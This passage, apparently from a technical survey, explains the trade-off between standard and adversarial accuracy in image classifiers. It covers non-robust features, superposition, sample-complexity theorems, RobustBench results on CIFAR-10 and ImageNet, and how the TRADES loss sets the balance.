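Nobody wrote down the features of a photograph in advance, so Ilyas and colleagues begin with a definition that fits any data. A feature is a function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. It is useful if E[y f(x)], its average agreement with the label, is positive. It is robustly useful if the average is still positive after an adversary has made the worst change to each input:

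E[ min over allowed δ of y f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Useful features that fail the second test are called non-robust. In the constructed dataset, the strong feature scores 0.90 before the change and 0.84 after it, while a weak feature's score falls from 0.03 to −0.03.

To find out whether photographs contain non-robust features, Ilyas and colleagues made a training set in which only those features could be useful. They first trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. For each training photograph, they picked one of the ten classes at random, changed the pixels slightly until the network assigned the photograph to that class, and then relabelled it with that class. They limited each change to an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, with pixel values between 0 and 1, which is too small for a person to notice much. A picture of a dog might now have the label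 "cat", and the whole set would look mislabelled to a person.

They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels. It got 63.3% right. If the tiny changes had been meaningless, it should have done no better than guessing, which gives 10%.

A sceptic could suspect that the changes smuggled in a little of what a cat visibly looks like. Ilyas and colleagues report that Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found that it could account for only a small amount of accuracy. A second version of the experiment deals with it more directly. This time they moved every class to the next one on the list, so that all dogs became "frogs" and all frogs became "horses". A network that learned from visible shapes would then call real dogs frogs and get almost everything wrong. The new network still got 43.7% right. They repeated both versions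 on Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs of nine kinds of animal:

| Training set | Test accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered and relabelled at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered and relabelled as the next class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, removing non-robust features from CIFAR-10. For each training photograph, they started with an unrelated picture and changed it until a robust network's internal representation of it matched that of the photograph. Ordinary training on the resulting pictures gave a standard accuracy of 85.4%, and 48.2% of test images survived attacks with a budget of 0.25, compared with 4.5% after ordinary training on the original photographs. When they built the pictures with an ordinary network instead, training on them gave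 almost no robustness.

*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* discusses the objection that the new network merely copied the old one, whose outputs determined the labels. Ilyas and colleagues reply that the experiment also works when the two networks have different architectures, so the new one cannot be copying parameters. If it copies features, those features must be useful, or the copy would fail on real photographs. This reply seems right, but it leaves open how generally useful the features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good representations from them alone.

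Not all successful attacks exploit such features. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed harmful changes that exploit quirks of one classifier. According to Ilyas and colleagues, a new network trained on them learns nothing that carries over to real photographs. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls them "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots of a particular set of weights. The difference matters for the trade-off because removing a blind spot discards no information about the data.

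### Do the fragile features add anything?

The relabelling experiment gives good evidence that photographs contain features that are predictive but fragile. The theorem also requires these features to add information that no robust feature carries, which the experiment doesn't test. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small details that people also see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. If a network already recognises the whole cat, a fragile whisker detector may add little information.

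People recognise photographs well and faint noise rarely misleads them, which is a reason to doubt that brittle features carry unique information. Tsipras and colleagues answer that networks beat people on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle features that people ignore.

Medical images offer a more direct comparison. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, repeated the random relabelling on five sets of low-resolution medical images and also trained robust networks on the originals. For PathMNIST, a set of tissue images, the accuracies (averaged over classes) were:

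| Network | Ordinary images | Blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 88.6% | 24.9% |
| Adversarial training | 76.1% | 45.8% |
| Trained on relabelled images only | 59.2% | Not much above guessing |

Guessing would be right 11% of the time. Across the five datasets, discouraging non-robust features lowered accuracy on ordinary images by between 2% and 12%, and on most datasets it considerably improved accuracy on corrupted images. This resembles the badly calibrated sensor, where a natural disturbance disrupted the weak features without any attacker.

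The loss of accuracy on ordinary images would be expected if the fragile features held extra information, but adversarial training can also reduce accuracy because the network is too small or there is too little data. The gain on corrupted images may be overstated. Training the ordinary networks on corrupted images might have narrowed the gap, but Mouton and colleagues did not do this, and they tested only artificial corruptions.

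### Superposition: features that share space

Another explanation is that the fragility comes from how a network stores its features. Each layer describes an input with a fixed number of values. If every feature had its own direction at right angles to all the others, a layer with 512 values could hold only 512 features. In superposition, the network stores more features than that by letting their directions overlap. ResNet-18, a common image network, has to distinguish 1,000 classes using a description with 512 values.

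The overlap causes interference. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the reading for feature j as

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

where aᵢ is how active feature i is, vᵢ is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other features. Suppose a feature overlaps by 0.1 with each of 200 others. An ordinary image might fully activate three of these, which adds at most 0.3, and the network can learn to disregard that much. An attacker who activates all 200 by just 0.05, with the signs chosen so that the effects add up, contributes 1, as much as the feature itself when fully active.

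The arithmetic is similar to that of the averaging classifier, but on this account, as Stevinson and colleagues point out, the same feature can be robust in one network and brittle in another, depending on what it overlaps with. A designer might then be able to keep the feature and change how the network stores it.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks that compressed 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstructed them. When features occurred more rarely, the networks made them overlap more and generally became more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced the overlap. Gorton and Lewis also argue that a new network can learn from the altered images in the relabelling experiment because those images contain interfering combinations of useful features.

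Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in ResNet-18, so they measured it indirectly. They used the errors of a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller model trained to break down a layer's activity into separate features. These errors should be larger when more features overlap, and they were smaller for more robust networks. In the last stage of the network, attacked images activated 2.8 times as many features as clean ones. These results fit the account but don't show how much of the vulnerability superposition causes, as Gorton and Lewis acknowledge.

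Stevinson and colleagues varied superposition more directly. In an artificial task, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed when the network had as many dimensions as classes. When they kept the dimensions fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily. They then trained vision transformers, a widely used type of image network, on CIFAR-10 with a narrow layer just before the output. When that layer had only two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes predicted the pattern of the attacks well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was 0.16. Standard accuracy rose from 58.7% with two dimensions to 89.3% with ten, so in this case less interference went along with better performance, but it required a wider layer.

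These correlations concern the form of attacks, not how often they succeed. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, not that it is necessary. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also cautions that the formula for the attack does not establish that superposition is the source of the vulnerability.

Gorton and Lewis argue that a network made robust by reducing superposition would lose some capacity, because superposition allows it to behave like a much larger network. If superposition were the main source of adversarial vulnerability, robustness would therefore require this loss. However, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training doesn't always reduce superposition. They also used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features each layer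 was using. Adversarial training could double the number of features on tasks with two classes and cut it by up to 60% on tasks with ten. Small networks tended to lose features and large ones to gain them. Gorton and Lewis may have seen only reductions in ResNet-18 because their networks had the harder task of classifying ImageNet photographs.

Bereska and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and found that the deeper layers used up to four times as many features after adversarial training, but there was no such increase in networks a quarter of the normal width. They suggest that becoming robust without losing ability may require enough capacity for these additional features. More capacity would not help with the dataset of Tsipras and colleagues, because any accuracy above 95% comes entirely from features that the adversary can reverse.

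## Is the conflict unavoidable, or a limit of data and models?

Tsipras and colleagues built their dataset to produce a conflict between accuracy and robustness, so their theorem doesn't settle whether the same conflict exists for photographs. A classifier that is both accurate and robust on photographs might exist even though nobody has trained one. If one does, a larger model, more data or a better training method could remove the trade-off. If not, developers can only decide which errors to accept.

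Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, argue that a classifier can be both robust and accurate, since perturbations within the usual budgets don't change how people label photographs. However, this shows only that a robust classifier can match human accuracy, which some networks exceed.

### How far apart the classes are

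Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, looked for evidence in the images themselves. For each image in four datasets, they found the most similar training image from a different class and measured the ℓ∞ distance between the two, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Even the smallest distances were well above the usual budgets:

| Dataset | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class | Smallest distance between training images of different classes | Usual ε |
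|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |

These figures exclude a few faulty images. SVHN, for example, contains one picture twice with different labels, so no classifier can get both copies right.

If the classes are more than 2ε apart, assigning each input to the class with the nearest member is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. With the CIFAR-10 figures, a picture of a dog is at distance 0 from the dogs and at least 0.212 from every other class. A change of at most 0.031 leaves it within 0.031 of the dogs and at least 0.181 from every other class, so it is still classified as a dog. The rule is robust to any change smaller than 0.106, half the gap. The dataset of Tsipras and colleagues has no gap, because normal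 distributions extend indefinitely and the two classes overlap.

However, the class of dogs includes every picture of a dog that could ever turn up, and a developer has only a sample. A new photograph of a dog may be far from every training image, and the nearest one may show a ship against a similar background. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem covers the full classes, while their measurements cover only the available images. They argue that any close pairs of images from different classes must be too rare to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness on those sets should still be possible.

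The measured gaps are weaker evidence than they seem. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and the ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest difference between corresponding values, so two unrelated photographs will nearly always be more than 2ε apart, whatever they show. Even if someone assigned the labels at random, the classes would be almost entirely separated and the nearest-class rule would still work on the images in the set, but no classifier could do better than guessing on new images. The measurements do rule out the possibility that the trade-off on these benchmarks comes from images of different classes lying within the budget of each other.

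### Robust on the training images only

Trained networks fall well short of what the theorem allows. When Yang and colleagues trained a network adversarially on CIFAR-10, it classified 93% of the training images correctly under attack but only 44% of the test images. Without an attack, it classified 99.8% of the training images and 83.5% of the test images correctly, compared with 93.8% of the test images after ordinary training. The network was large enough to be accurate and robust on the images it had seen, but much of its robustness and some of its accuracy didn't carry over to new ones.

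Some of the lost accuracy comes from the training method. Yang and colleagues added dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training so that it relies less on accidents of the training set. For networks trained with TRADES on SVHN, this raised standard accuracy from 91.9% to 94.1% and accuracy under attack from 54.4% to 62.4%. Ordinary training with dropout still had a higher standard accuracy, at 96.7%. Dropout helped less on CIFAR-10, where it improved the standard accuracy of the adversarially trained network by less than two points and left its accuracy under attack at about 43%.

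On MNIST, robustness and accuracy hardly conflicted. The larger of two networks reached 99.6% standard accuracy with TRADES and 99.5% with ordinary training, and the TRADES network had 98.7% accuracy under attack.

### Models that are too simple

A robust classifier may also be unattainable because the chosen type of model can't express it. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, constructs a task where this happens. Each feature independently equals the label (+1 or −1) with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. The adversary can change each feature by up to 0.5.

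Suppose a linear classifier adds up 40,000 features, each either +1 or −1. The sum lies on average 800 on the correct side of zero, with a standard deviation of 200, so the classifier is right 99.997% of the time. But an adversary who can change each feature by up to 0.5 can move the sum by 20,000. Rounding every feature to +1 or −1 before adding restores the original input exactly, so the robust accuracy is also 99.997%.

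Linear classifiers cannot round their inputs, so for them the conflict between standard and robust accuracy is real. Using a single feature gives 51% standard accuracy and 51% robust accuracy. Adding up three features raises standard accuracy to 51.5% but lowers robust accuracy to 13.3%, because the adversary can overturn any two-to-one majority. Someone who tested only linear models would see a trade-off much like the one Tsipras and colleagues described, and might blame the data. In the dataset Tsipras and colleagues used, however, the weak features vary continuously, so rounding cannot recover their original values.

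The conflict is harder to avoid in Nakkiran's second task. One tiny feature reveals the label, and the other features determine it only through a function that takes exponentially long to compute. An ordinary classifier uses the tiny feature and is always right. The adversary can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to compute the function. A perfect robust classifier exists, but no practical computer could run it. Nakkiran concedes that such a function is unlikely to occur in nature and suggests a milder version in which the function is too complex for networks of a given size.

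A robust classifier may be impractical to find even if it takes little computation to run. Nakkiran cites a construction by Bubeck and colleagues in which no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier, under standard cryptographic assumptions. Bubeck and colleagues also show that where a robust classifier exists, a manageable number of examples often contains enough information to identify one, so the obstacle in their construction is computing time.

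It is less clear whether model size limits the robustness of image networks. Mądry and colleagues found that larger networks were more robust, up to a point. Raghunathan and colleagues object that modern networks can fit even randomly labelled training images, so a lack of capacity can't be the whole explanation. The 93% accuracy on attacked training images supports their objection. But a network could be large enough to memorise its training set and still be too small to learn a rule that holds for new images.

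### Robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found a task in which the only obstacle is a shortage of examples. Each feature equals a class average plus normally distributed noise, and the two classes have opposite averages. Suppose there are 10,000 features, each average is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. The developer doesn't know which averages are positive. To estimate them, the developer flips the signs of the examples from the negative class, averages all the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier:

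| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy (ε = 0.5 in ℓ∞) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.99% | Almost 0% |
| 4 | Almost 100% | About 29% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | About 99.5% |

When the classifier is trained on one example, its weights are mostly noise. The effects of this noise largely cancel on ordinary inputs. But an adversary who knows the weights can push every feature in the harmful direction, so that the noise in each weight adds to the harm instead of cancelling. Training on more examples averages out the noise. With unlimited examples, standard and robust accuracy are both practically 100%, so this task does not force a trade-off between them.

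Schmidt and colleagues prove a general version that applies to every model and training method. When the noise is low enough for a single example to give good standard accuracy, good robust accuracy can require a number of examples roughly proportional to ε²√d, where ε is the most the adversary can change each feature and d is the number of features. In the proof, the adversary subtracts the best estimate of the class averages that can be made from the examples. If there are few examples, this estimate is no larger than ε in any feature, and subtracting it makes the two classes look alike. The same shift works for every input of a class, so a systematic change in the data could cause the same errors without an attacker.

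The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends heavily on the type of data. If every feature is either +1 or −1, a thresholding step like Nakkiran's rounding makes one example enough for robust accuracy as well as standard accuracy. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and when Schmidt and colleagues built thresholding into a network, the network needed far fewer MNIST examples to become robust. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colours vary continuously. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy levelled off with far fewer examples than robust accuracy did.

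### Correct examples that increase the error

Adversarial training adds altered copies of the training examples with their correct labels, and it's natural to assume that more correct examples can't do harm. Raghunathan and colleagues disprove this with a regression problem small enough to solve by hand. Suppose the true relationship is

y = 4x₁ + 0x₂ + 2x₃,

and the learner has one example, x = (0, 0, 1) with y = 2. Many sets of coefficients fit it. The learner chooses the set with the smallest sum of squares, which is (0, 0, 2). Now the learner receives a second correct example, x = (1, 1, 0) with y = 4. The smallest coefficients that fit both examples are (2, 2, 2).

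The coefficient of x₁ has moved from 0 towards its true value of 4, but the coefficient of x₂ has moved away from its true value of 0. This is a bad exchange if x₂ varies much more than x₁ in ordinary inputs. If x₁ and x₂ are uncorrelated and their squares average 1 and 10, the mean squared error rises from

1 × 4² + 10 × 0² = 16

to

1 × 2² + 10 × 2² = 44.

The second example is correct. The harm comes from the learner's preference for small coefficients, which spreads the new information equally over x₁ and x₂ even though a mistake about x₂ adds ten times as much to the error as an equal mistake about x₁. If x₁² and x₂² both averaged 1, the error would fall from 16 to 8. A third example such as (1, −1, 0) would remove the error, because only the true coefficients fit all three examples.

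Raghunathan and colleagues show the same effect with small changes to the inputs. In their example, the true function is a staircase, and a straight line through a few training points fits it well almost everywhere. Adding slightly shifted copies of each point forces the fitted curve to be flat around those points, and the smoothest curve that does this is far from the staircase elsewhere. The problem disappears with more training points. Similarly, in their CIFAR-10 experiments, adversarial training reduced standard accuracy less when the networks had more labelled training images.

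### Unlabelled data as a remedy

In the staircase example, the ordinary model is right about most new points, so it can supply labels for them. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) uses this idea in a method called robust self-training, which removes most of the accuracy loss on the staircase. The developer trains an ordinary model on the labelled data, uses it to label many unlabelled inputs, and then trains a robust model on both sets. The unlabelled inputs keep the robust model's predictions close to the ordinary model's where ordinary inputs are common.

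Raghunathan and colleagues prove that self-training on unlabelled inputs completely removes the trade-off in linear regression. The self-trained model's standard error is no higher than the ordinary model's, and its robust error equals its standard error. The proof assumes that the labels contain no noise, that changes within the budget never alter the true answer, and that unlabelled inputs are unlimited.

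They also tested the method on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images. Each cell gives standard accuracy followed by accuracy under attack, with a budget of 8/255:

| Training method | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% / 0.8% | 96.4% / 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% / 45.8% | 91.8% / 58.5% |
| TRADES | 84.0% / 55.4% | 89.7% / 63.1% |

Both robust methods improved on both measures. Ordinary training can use the extra images too, so the fair comparison is with ordinary training in the same column. By that comparison, the loss of standard accuracy fell from 7.9 points to 4.6 for adversarial training and from 11.2 to 6.7 for TRADES, a reduction of about two fifths in each case. This is good evidence that a shortage of data causes part of the trade-off on CIFAR-10, but it doesn't show what causes the rest.

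Models can gain some kinds of robustness without losing standard accuracy, even without extra data. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks on rotated and shifted images, accuracy on the worst rotation and shift rose from 0.2% to 73.9%, and standard accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. Self-training improved both figures slightly more.

### Two theorems from October 2026

Two recent theorems address whether the conflict remains when data is not limited. In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) compare the binary classifier with the lowest possible standard error to the one with the lowest possible robust error. They allow any division of the inputs into two regions, so limits on model complexity don't affect the comparison.

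They measure how far apart the two classifiers are with the Hausdorff distance. This is the greatest distance from any point in one classifier's positive region to the other's positive region, taken in both directions. Within any bounded part of the input space, they prove that it is at most

C√ε if the optimal boundary may have corners, and

Cε if the boundary is smooth,

where C doesn't depend on ε. Cutting the budget to a hundredth therefore cuts the limit to a tenth in the first case and to a hundredth in the second. An earlier limit shrank only in proportion to ε^(1/(d+2)), which hardly changes with ε when there are thousands of features.

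The theorem's assumptions allow a rough conversion from Hausdorff distance to lost standard accuracy. Inputs between the two boundaries lie close to the optimal one, where the classes are almost equally likely, so misclassifying them adds few errors. If the boundary is smooth, the width of the strip between the two and the difference in class likelihood inside it are both at most proportional to ε, so the loss of standard accuracy should shrink at least as fast as ε². If the boundary has corners, the loss should shrink at least as fast as ε.

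The theorem is hard to apply to photographs. Morris and colleagues assume that the densities of the two classes change gradually and cross at the boundary, whereas Yang and colleagues assume an empty gap between classes. In the smooth case, C typically grows in proportion to the number of features. For a classifier trained on a finite sample, Morris and colleagues also require at least about ε^(−kd) examples, with k between 1.5 and 3. At ε = 0.03 and k = 1.5, ignoring constants, that is about 37,000 examples for two features and 10²³ for ten. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, the number has about 7,000 digits. That many examples would be enough, but nobody has shown that a robust classifier needs them, and photographs occupy only a small part of the space that the theorem has to cover.

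Morris and colleagues present their result as a complement to earlier work on overly simple models. They describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as one about linear classifiers, but it covers every classifier. The two results are compatible because Morris and colleagues show how quickly the loss of accuracy shrinks as ε approaches zero, while Tsipras and colleagues show how large it can be at a particular ε.

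Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, proves that adversarial training can reduce standard accuracy even with unlimited data. The models are simplified transformers that learn a new task from labelled examples in their input, without parameter updates. In each task, the two classes are normally distributed with opposite means. If all the informative features have the same variance, adversarial training does not reduce standard accuracy. If their variances differ, it reduces standard accuracy by a fixed amount, however many training tasks and examples the model receives.

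Two features are enough to see why. Let the noisy feature average ±2 with a standard deviation of 2, and the steady feature ±0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The steady feature is the better guide on ordinary inputs, but an adversary with an ℓ2 budget of 0.6 can reverse it. The best classifier for ordinary inputs weights each feature by its mean divided by its variance. The best classifier under attack adds a constant to each variance before dividing, which takes most of the advantage away from the steady feature:

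| Classifier | Weight of steady feature relative to noisy one | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on ordinary inputs | 25 to 1 | 99.6% | 46% |
| Best under attack | 1.3 to 1 | 90.6% | 79.6% |

These figures follow from the true means and variances, so more data cannot change them. A more complex model wouldn't help either, because the best robust classifier of any kind for this kind of data is linear, and Kumano proves that adversarial training approaches it. Reducing the budget from 0.6 to 0.06 does help, leaving the best robust classifier with a loss of less than a hundredth of a percentage point of standard accuracy. This is consistent with Morris and colleagues' theorem, which implies that the loss shrinks rapidly as the budget falls.

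### Inputs within reach of each other

Sometimes no classifier can be both correct and robust on every input. If two inputs from different classes are at most ε apart, as in Zhang and colleagues' striped example, a classifier that gives the right label everywhere within ε of one input gets the other wrong. If they are between ε and 2ε apart, a classifier can get both right when they are unperturbed, but the point halfway between them is within ε of both. Any label there is wrong for one of them, so at most one can count towards robust accuracy.

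Real systems can face this conflict when the budget for changes to the input is large. Speed-limit signs for 30 and 80 differ by only a few strokes, so a budget that allows enough dirt or tape to turn a 3 into an 8 allows one sign to become the other. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a result by Min and colleagues that the trade-off persists even with infinite data when the changes are large enough to alter the true answer. Developers could use a sharper camera or a map of speed limits, or narrow the robustness claim to smaller changes. If the problem is a wrong label, as with the duplicate picture in SVHN, they should correct the label.

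### Telling the causes apart

A developer can get some idea of the cause by comparing robust accuracy on the training and test images. If it is high on the training images but low on the test images, the likely problem is too little data or a training method that overfits. If it is low even on the training images, the model may be too simple, the search for good parameters may have failed, or the classes may be too close together. This comparison doesn't show how much accuracy would still be lost with ideal data and training. Nobody knows that for photographs, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) still lists as an open question whether robust training can avoid losing useful non-robust features.

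| Cause | Where it has been shown | What would remove the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Task: classes within the budget of each other | Zhang and colleagues' stripes | A smaller budget, an input that separates the classes, or corrected labels |
| Task: overlapping classes whose most informative features are fragile | Tsipras and colleagues' dataset; Kumano's normally distributed classes | A smaller budget or a new source of robust information, but not more data or a larger model |
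| Model class: too simple to express a robust classifier | Nakkiran's features of +1 and −1 | A more expressive model, if it is practical to run and train |
| Data: too few examples | Schmidt and colleagues' noisy averages; Raghunathan and colleagues' regression | More labelled examples or, in some cases, unlabelled ones |
| Training method: a good classifier exists but training misses it | Yang and colleagues' SVHN networks, in part | Better training, such as dropout, unless finding the classifier takes too much computation |

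## CIFAR-10 and ImageNet: how much accuracy robust training costs

Researchers can measure the trade-off on photographs, whatever its cause, by training a robust network with present methods and comparing its standard accuracy with that of an ordinary one. Most of this work uses CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K. CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images, and the usual budget is 8/255 in ℓ∞ (eight brightness steps). ImageNet-1K has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Its images are larger, and the usual budget is 4/255.

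### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Robust accuracy is hard to compare between papers if every team chooses its own attack. Most teams therefore use AutoAttack, a fixed suite of four attacks. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their step size automatically, and one of these targets particular wrong classes. The third searches for the nearest point on the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the network's outputs. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that help. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail.

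RobustBench is a public leaderboard of AutoAttack results. It restricts the kinds of model it accepts because some designs defeat standard attacks without being robust. It also invites adaptive attacks, which target a specific defence, and lists the lowest robust accuracy from any attack as the "best known" figure.

The two figures can differ considerably. In four cases on the leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, developers added a component to an existing robust network and AutoAttack showed a gain:

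| Added component | Existing network | With component, AutoAttack | With component, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the 2024 CIFAR-10 record holder | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, on a 2023 CIFAR-10 network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In every case, a better attack brought the result below that of the existing network. MeanSparse replaces internal values close to their average with the average. Small changes to the input then don't affect those values, so an attack that follows the slope of the loss gets no direction from them. The better attack calculates the slope as if MeanSparse were smooth. For the neural ODE block, reusing harmful changes computed on the existing network was enough.

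The robust accuracy of TRADES on CIFAR-10 also fell, from the roughly 57% that Zhang and colleagues reported for their method to 53.08% when it was later tested with AutoAttack.

### Six years of results on CIFAR-10

The table below tracks the best known results on RobustBench, with those from before 2024 included as history. All the networks are WideResNets, a common design, and the two numbers in each name give the network's depth and width. The last column compares each standard accuracy with 96.0%, the published figure for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10.

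| Year | Training | Network | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Loss of standard accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 8.86 |
| 2019 | TRADES | 34-10 | 84.92% | 53.08% | 11.08 |
| 2020 | Larger network | 70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% | 10.71 |
| 2021 | 1 million generated images | 70-16 | 88.54% | 64.20% | 7.46 |
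| 2023 | 50 million generated images | 70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 2.75 |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 2.32 |

These losses are approximate. The ordinary WideResNet-28-10 that RobustBench itself tested had a standard accuracy of 94.78% (and a robust accuracy of zero), and using it as the baseline would make every loss 1.2 points smaller. There are no published results for ordinary networks of the two largest shapes. Training an ordinary network on the generated images might also improve its accuracy, as Raghunathan and colleagues found with unlabelled images.

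*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust models from RobustBench with ordinary ones. For the 41 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 with a published ordinary result for exactly the same architecture, the average drop in accuracy was 7.9 points. The drop was 14.0 points on CIFAR-100 and only 4.0 on CIFAR-10 with a weaker perturbation budget of 0.5 in ℓ2. These averages include many old models, so they overstate the accuracy lost with the best current training.

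A developer who doesn't need robustness can choose any architecture, and Bunzel gives 99.5% as the best ordinary result on CIFAR-10. The 2024 record holder for robustness misclassifies 632 of the 10,000 unaltered test images, compared with 400 for the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 and 50 for the best ordinary network. Its accuracy is 5.8 points lower than the best ordinary network's, which means more than twelve times as many errors.

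The break-even calculation from the 100-image example also applies here. The record holder makes fewer errors than the ordinary WideResNet-28-10 if more than about 3% of inputs have undergone their worst-case change. Against the best ordinary network, the threshold is about 7%, assuming that network has no robust accuracy.

### Results on ImageNet

Networks of ordinary size lose more accuracy to robust training on ImageNet. In *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022), three sizes of one transformer design reached standard accuracies of 80.4%, 81.7% and 82.7% with ordinary training, and about 10 points less with adversarial training. Bunzel found an average loss of 8.5 points across 30 robust ImageNet models. One of them was 0.39 points more accurate than its ordinary counterpart, but the figures for the ordinary models come from the original training recipes, which developers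 have since improved.

The most robust ImageNet model compared here comes from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024). It has about a billion parameters and reaches 83.9% standard accuracy and 71.0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. The previous best, a Swin-L network with 197 million parameters, reached 78.9% and 59.6%. The new model is more accurate on ordinary images than the ordinary transformers of 2022, but it was trained on far more images. Its standard accuracy is still below the best ordinary ImageNet result in Bunzel's comparison, which is 91.0%.

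Larger networks tend to have higher standard and robust accuracy, so a ranking of models can hide the trade-off between the two. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four robust networks on the same 1,000 images. The smallest has a standard accuracy of 71.0% and a robust accuracy of 42.2%, while Swin-L has 79.7% and 62.3%. The trade-off appears only when developers train the same network on the same data in two ways.

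### How TRADES sets the balance

In the CIFAR-10 table, TRADES has a lower standard accuracy than the adversarial training of 2018 but a much higher robust accuracy, with a network of the same shape. Its loss includes a weight that lets developers choose the balance. For two classes, labelled +1 and −1, the network produces a score f(x) and outputs the class that matches its sign. The loss for one example is

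φ( f(x) y ) + max over x′ within ε of φ( f(x) f(x′) / λ ),

where φ is a function that falls as its input rises, such as log₂(1 + e^(−a)) for an input a. The product f(x)y is positive when the output is right, and f(x)f(x′) is positive when the outputs for the original and changed images agree.

Suppose that the label is +1 and the network's score is 2. Training on this example has three steps:

1. Search for the change within the budget that makes the second term largest. Say it reduces the score to −1.
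2. Calculate the loss. The first term is φ(2), or 0.18. With λ = 1, the second is φ(−2), or 3.07.
3. Adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the sum, then repeat with other examples.

If training raises the score of the changed image from −1 to 1, the second term falls by 2.9. With λ = 10, the same improvement would reduce it by only 0.3, so training would do much less to make the two outputs agree. A smaller λ therefore favours robustness over standard accuracy. Many programs instead multiply the second term by a weight β, so a larger β favours robustness.

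Zhang and colleagues designed the loss as a smooth substitute for a weighted sum of standard error and boundary error. The earlier example with one noisy feature and one steady but fragile one shows how the weight affects the result. If a designer picks the linear classifier that minimises

standard error + β × boundary error,

the exact error rates give:

| Weight β | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
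|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 46.2% |
| 0.25 | 97.9% | 73.7% |
| 0.5 | 95.7% | 77.5% |
| 1 | 90.6% | 79.6% |

The first increase in β lowers standard accuracy by 1.7 points and raises robust accuracy by 27.5. The last increase lowers standard accuracy by 5.1 points and raises robust accuracy by only 2.1. A developer who aims for the highest robust accuracy may therefore lose much more standard accuracy than they gain in robust accuracy. Real networks will produce different numbers, and the weights that developers use with the smooth loss, such as β = 5, are not on the same scale as the ones here.

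No row in this table is better than another on both measures, so the rows form a frontier. Changing β selects a point on that frontier, whereas a better method or more data can move it.

### More images, larger networks and longer training

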